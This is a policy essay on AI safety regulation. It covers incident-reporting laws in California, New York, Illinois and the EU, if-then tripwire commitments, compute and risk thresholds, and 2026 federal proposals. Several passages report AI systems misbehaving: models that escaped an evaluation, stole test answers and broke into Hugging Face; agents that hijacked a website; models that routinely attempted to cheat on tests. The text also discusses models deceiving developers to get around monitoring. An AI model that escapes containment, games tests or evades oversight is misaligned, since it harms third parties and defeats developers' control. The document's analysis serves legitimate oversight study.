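Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the relevant authority if someone's life is in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. According to a state Assembly committee's analysis of the bill, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual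 harm.

New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. The version the legislature passed in June would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute. The final law dropped that ban and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), closely follows SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

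Illinois's governor signed the third law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. SB 315 is the only one of the three to require an independent audit of a developer's safety practices, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions and enforcement as otherwise nearly identical.

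The European Union's AI Act goes further. Companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. A voluntary code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Most large developers have signed it, but Meta has not. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

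In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey compares the state laws. He thinks lawmakers should start with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The institute is generally sceptical of regulation, so his support suggests that process rules appeal well beyond supporters of SB 1047.

### Cost and the slide towards heavier rules

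Critics of process rules object to their cost. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do the most expensive things on their list, such as assessing risks and releasing models in stages. Bommasani and colleagues add that companies already produce much of the information for their own use. These are good answers about the cost to companies, but they overlook the cost to governments. The California report cites an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyberattacks will cost the federal government billions of dollars over ten years, though the benefits are expected to be greater.

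Costs also rise if every state writes a different law. Londono's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Cato Institute, 2026) calls such a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and argues for one federal law that overrides the states. The three state laws have avoided most of this problem by copying one another. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a national standard, and a draft federal bill follows them closely, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The laws may cost companies little because they require little beyond what companies were already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest ones had failed, while modest ones close to industry practice had become law.

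Companies also fear that handing over information will lead to heavier rules, since it could later be used to justify a ban. Casper and colleagues accept that this happens, but argue that in such a case the information would have persuaded elected lawmakers, and that a democracy should not be protected from facts about the products it uses.

That reply is convincing only if lawmakers wait for the facts. Illinois added its audit requirement before California had published its first annual summary of incidents, so Illinois cannot have learned from it. An audit is still a process rule, though, and it could improve the evidence by checking what companies report. A harder problem is that incident reports record only harm. A legislature that relied on them would learn nothing about the products that worked, and would need another source to judge what benefits a ban would remove.

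### Would the law have caught the Hugging Face breach?

The most serious objection is that companies will produce paperwork and lawmakers will learn little from it. Bommasani and colleagues discuss "transparency washing", in which disclosure takes the place of real change, and note that compliance has been low even where reporting bad reactions to vaccines is compulsory. Whistleblowers might fill some of the gaps, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of employees it protects.

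The first prominent test of the reporting duty came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. According to Pho, California said the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. All three state laws list the same four kinds of reportable incident.

| Reportable incident | Did the breach fit? |
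|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, causing death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm | No, the damage was far too small |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Possibly |

A breach must meet three conditions to count as the fourth kind. First, the model must have used deception against its developer. OpenAI's models got around their restrictions and stole the answers to a test, but they may have just used whatever worked, and the public doesn't know whether they hid what they did. Second, the deception must not have come from a test designed to provoke it. The breach probably meets this condition, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability inside a closed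 system, not trying to make them deceive anyone. Third, the incident must show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, since nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

The definition is also circular. To decide whether the models were deceptive, officials would need to know what instructions the models had, how hard the test system was to escape and how OpenAI discovered the breach. A report is supposed to supply that information, but a company has to file one only if the facts are already known to point to deception. Even then, the law requires little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description.

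European rules fit the breach better. The EU code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, with no need to show deception. It is less clear whether this duty covers models that were never released, such as one of the two that attacked Hugging Face.

Voluntary disclosure brought several breaches to light, as an opponent of reporting laws could point out, but it missed at least one. OpenAI did not say that its models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face until five days after Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed breaches of their own. Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published Pho's article, reported that in September Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which AI agents had hijacked a German website. SB 53 did not cover that incident or the ones at Anthropic and Meta.

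### A wider definition

Arnold and Llerena want companies to report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures, whether or not anyone is hurt. They would allow more time for less urgent reports, let companies submit some of them anonymously, and give agencies the power to revise the rules and investigate. They also want more information about unreleased models, which are usually more capable than public ones and may have fewer safeguards.

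A very broad duty could instead bury the important cases. Arnold and Llerena themselves cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, so a duty to report every attempt could produce too many reports. The California report warned about this and advised starting with a narrow list of harms and reviewing it regularly. A rule requiring a report whenever a model entered an outsider's computer system without permission would also be narrow, but it would have covered the known breaches of 2026 without requiring anyone to judge a model's intentions.

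SB 53 followed the first half of the report's advice more closely than the second. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated". But the annual review it requires from the Department of Technology covers only the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. Any change to the definition of an incident would have to come from the legislature. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it.

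*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer also helped write the California report, still calls SB 53 a critical first step. It recommends, however, that California ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. Under the current definition, the first summary need not mention any of the known 2026 breaches.

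## Can the trigger for a rule be written down in advance?

Legislators can decide how much evidence would justify a stricter rule before incident reports arrive, by passing an if-then rule. The reports alone can't settle that question. Under American unemployment insurance, people who have used up their benefits get extra weeks when the share of a state's insured workers claiming benefits averages at least 5 per cent over 13 weeks and is at least a fifth higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. The extra weeks begin without Congress having to vote on whether there is a recession.

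### An agreement between people who disagree

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the same idea for AI, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to give someone with no relevant expertise a substantial chance, perhaps above 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon by advising them. The imagined user went to college and has about $50,000 and six months.

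A developer whose model reaches the tripwire may release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also store the model's weights where terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot meet both requirements must not release or keep the model.

People who expect a model to reach the tripwire soon can support this rule because it would soon bring safeguards, and people who think no model ever will can support it because they expect to pay only for testing. Suppose the safeguards cost $1 billion a year and the tests $20 million. A sceptic who sees a 2 per cent chance that any model will reach the tripwire expects the rule to cost $40 million a year, including the tests. He might accept that, though he would oppose spending $1 billion on safeguards now.

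The two sides still have to agree on what happens when a tripwire is crossed. Karnofsky notes that a danger might justify tighter security for a company's private model but not losing a model that anyone can download. He also thinks if-then rules suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, which would include most of the distress linked to chatbots.

Nobody can directly test whether a model has reached the tripwire, because that would involve making a weapon. Developers mostly ask models questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails them is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. The tests become less useful as models improve and more of them pass, until a developer has to run expensive studies or assume that its model has reached the tripwire.

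### What happened when models reached company thresholds

Sixteen companies promised in 2024 to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, a fixed baseline that avoids the problem of measuring each model only against its predecessor. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it.

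In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI switched on stronger safeguards without knowing whether a model had crossed the threshold that required them. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that its new agent could help a novice do severe biological harm. The thresholds worked as intended in those cases, since the companies treated doubt as a reason for caution.

But a company can rewrite its own thresholds. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a commitment to regular risk reports. It argued that a pause by one careful company would let less careful ones set the pace. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones.

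Karnofsky had recommended escape clauses of this kind because rules that bind only responsible companies can put them at a disadvantage. That disadvantage is a good argument for a law that binds every developer. But an escape clause in a voluntary promise removes the protection when competition makes it most necessary.

Anthropic has since delayed training its next model from November 2026 to January to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). No incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). So a company can slow down without a trigger, but outsiders cannot count on it doing so. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their thresholds and justify any major change within 30 days, but lets them choose the thresholds.

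People can also get used to warning signs that would once have alarmed them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that someone in 2020 might have written a tripwire requiring a pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. Since models have now done this or come close, it argues that companies should pause. The example helps guard against complacency, but it is weak evidence of what people would have agreed to in 2020, because the paper's author chose the tripwire after seeing the results.

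### The factors in Article 7

The EU's AI Act imposes strict duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. Article 7 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, add uses to the high-risk list. A new use must fall within one of eight areas, including employment, education and policing, and be at least as risky as a use already listed. The Commission then considers eleven factors, most of which match the five tests.

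| Test | Matching factors in Article 7 |
|---|---|
| Seriousness | How intense the harm could be and how many people it could affect; whether it is reversible; whether those people are vulnerable or unable to opt out |
| Recurrence | How widely people use the system or are likely to use it |
| Case evidence | Harm already caused, or significant concerns about likely harm, shown for example by reports or documented allegations to authorities |
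| Public reaction | Only as documented concern about harm |
| Gap test | Whether EU law already provides effective redress, apart from claims for damages, and effective prevention |

The remaining factors are the system's purpose, the data it uses, how much it does without a person able to overrule it, and its benefits.

Well-documented concerns can be enough for the Commission to act before any harm occurs. Article 7 is weaker on recurrence, because it mentions how many people use a system but not the rate of harm. A popular system with a few hundred complaints could therefore look worse than a rarely used one that injures most of its users. Its gap test is also easier to pass than the one Dickinson would apply. He would leave much to the courts, whereas the Commission can list a use even if victims can sue for damages.

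Article 7 is more a checklist than a trigger, because it doesn't weight the factors or require the Commission to act, however strong the evidence. The Commission can also add uses only within the eight areas. A companion chatbot probably falls outside all of them, so even a series of deaths would not let the Commission add it under Article 7. To add a new area, the European Parliament and national governments would have to amend the Act.

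The Commission must also review the high-risk list and the list of banned practices, such as social scoring, once a year. It can propose a new ban but cannot impose one. A yearly review is useful for slow harms, which may never produce a single event that draws attention to them.

### What a computing-power threshold measures

Other legal triggers are numbers. The most common is the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model.

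| Calculations | Where | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | European Commission guidelines, 2025 | One sign that a model is "general-purpose", which brings duties such as documentation |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | A presumption of "systemic risk"; the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess the risks and report serious incidents |
| 10²⁶ | California, New York and Illinois | The model counts as a "frontier" model |

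Suppose a chip does 10¹⁵ calculations a second, roughly what a leading AI chip could do in 2023. One chip would need about 317 years to do 10²⁵ calculations, but 10,000 of them running at full speed would take less than 12 days. They would need about four months to reach 10²⁶.

None of these numbers marks a point where danger begins. Lawmakers use computing power as a rough stand-in for a model's abilities because developers can estimate it before training and outsiders can check it fairly easily. It becomes a worse stand-in over time. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ by mid-2025, so a threshold meant for a few exceptional models soon covered many. Developers also learn to get more ability from the same computing power, and can train a small model on a larger one's answers, so a dangerous model could stay below the threshold.

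Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to plan for replacing the measure itself as well as updating the threshold. The EU rule is flexible because the Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

### How much risk is too much?

Legislators care about the chance of a disaster rather than the amount of computing power. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung consider limiting that chance directly. For instance, a rule might prohibit any model that adds more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage.

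Regulators in other fields usually set such limits by comparing them with risks that people already accept. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that accidents at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death for people living nearby. Americans then had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit works out at about 1 in 2 million a year.

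Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, companies must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For an accident at one industrial site that kills 50 or more people, the agency's limit is a probability of 1 in 5,000 a year. SB 53 also uses 50 deaths or serious injuries to define a catastrophic risk, but sets no probability.

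AI risk estimates are too uncertain for limits like these, because the decision would depend on whose estimate the regulator used. The 2022 forecasting tournament's median estimates of human extinction from AI come to roughly 1 in 2,600 a year for the AI experts and 1 in 20,000 for the trained forecasters. Since extinction would kill everyone, these are also each person's yearly chance of dying that way. Under the British limits, the risk would be intolerable by the experts' estimate, but by the forecasters' it would be tolerable if developers took every reasonably practicable precaution.

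Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. They think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Siméon Campos and colleagues, in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), propose pairing each level of capability with the safeguards needed to keep the risk below the limit.

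Suppose the limit is 1 catastrophe in 10,000 years, and ten people a year would seriously try to use an unprotected model to make a weapon, each with a 1 in 100 chance of success. Safeguards would have to stop 99.9 per cent of the attempts, or 99.99 per cent if a hundred people a year tried. The method shows which assumptions matter, but nobody knows how many people would try.

### Triggers that come too late or start an argument

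A trigger has to leave lawmakers enough time to pass the rule before the danger arrives. Suppose models' scores on a hacking test rise by 10 points every six months, and a model that scores 80 is dangerous. A legislature that needs 18 months to pass a law has to start when scores reach 50. If a model might jump seven months ahead of the trend, as Claude Mythos Preview did at exploiting software flaws, the legislature has to start at about 38. Starting that early risks passing an unnecessary law, because scores may stop rising before they reach 80.

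In June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point about speed in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In September, Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* that consensus on federal AI regulation was "almost unimaginable this year".

Legislators can save time by delegating the power to act. In the example, a regulator who could make a rule in three months could wait until the score reached 75, or about 63 to allow for a jump. But elected legislators would then no longer judge the evidence themselves, as critics of Britain's new power over chatbots complained. The EU limits this problem by giving Parliament and national governments at least three months to block the Commission's additions to the high-risk list.

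A default expiry date is another safeguard, since a rule passed on weak evidence ends unless someone makes the case for keeping it. But useful rules can expire too. A 2015 American law that helps companies share information about cyberattacks lapsed in autumn 2025 during a budget dispute, despite support from both parties, and Congress at first revived it for only a few months.

Even when a trigger arrives in time, people can disagree about whether a model has met it. The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models rested on a disputed finding, and the government had published no standard for judging that finding. An executive order signed ten days earlier had given officials until 1 August to develop a benchmarking process for deciding which models counted as "covered frontier models". The deadline passed without public confirmation of a framework, according to Spencer Fane.

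Independent testing would help with such disputes. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguard that Anthropic added after the order and called it "extraordinarily strong". That judgement carries more weight than Anthropic's own, but the government was also a party to the dispute, so a tester that neither side controlled, using a test published in advance, would be more convincing.

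### The American proposals of 2026

Three federal proposals show how differently a trigger can work.

| Proposal | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, draft of June 2026 | Annual revenue above $500 million | Public safety framework, licensed outside auditor |
| | A new frontier model | Published report on its risks |
| | A critical safety incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
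| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | A model's hazard level | Safeguards that the government sets for that level |
| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | Training or internal use of a new frontier model | Risk assessment |
| | "Unacceptable risk to the public" | Government may block release, training or internal use |
| | "Significantly greater capabilities" | A wait before the model helps to improve its successors |

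Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the June draft. Its triggers are mostly easy to check, but revenue is a poor guide to danger because a company can train a powerful model before it sells anything. The auditors would have the hardest job, deciding whether a developer's framework achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* gives no figure for those levels. Developers would also choose their own auditors, who would be immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. CAISI could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or used obsolete methods.

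The draft would override state laws aimed at AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, many observers thought opposition from industry and members of Congress would stop it. In July, its sponsors introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, whose duties depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

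In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards, require independent audits and leave states free to go further. It cited that summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. When Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a frontier AI framework, Londono replied that any federal framework must override state laws.

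*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) comes closest to an if-then rule. Federal agencies and national laboratories would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, check them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. The proposal follows the way the government grades nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. But an AI model may gain new abilities when someone gives it better tools or instructions, whereas a microbe's hazards are fairly stable. Six months also looks optimistic after officials missed the August deadline.

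Anthropic's position on when the government may act seems to have changed during the autumn. *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported in October that the company had given lawmakers a draft limiting government action to imminent, catastrophic risks, with a threshold of 50 people. Critics objected to letting technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. The following month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would let the government block models posing an "unacceptable risk". This threshold is lower, since an unacceptable risk need not be imminent, but it is also much vaguer. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions.

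He suggests a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build the next one. Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days. The wait is meant to stop AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, and would give evaluators time to find problems. The right length would be hard to choose, and developers would probably argue about whether a new model was "significantly" more capable.

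*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic, but *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic. That makes the plan look less like one company's attempt to gain an advantage, though large companies could all benefit from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

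Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill has to survive a presidential veto. An if-then rule might suit a divided government, because the White House would be agreeing to tests, with further requirements only if a model crossed a threshold. The pending proposals leave agencies, auditors or the companies to set that threshold.
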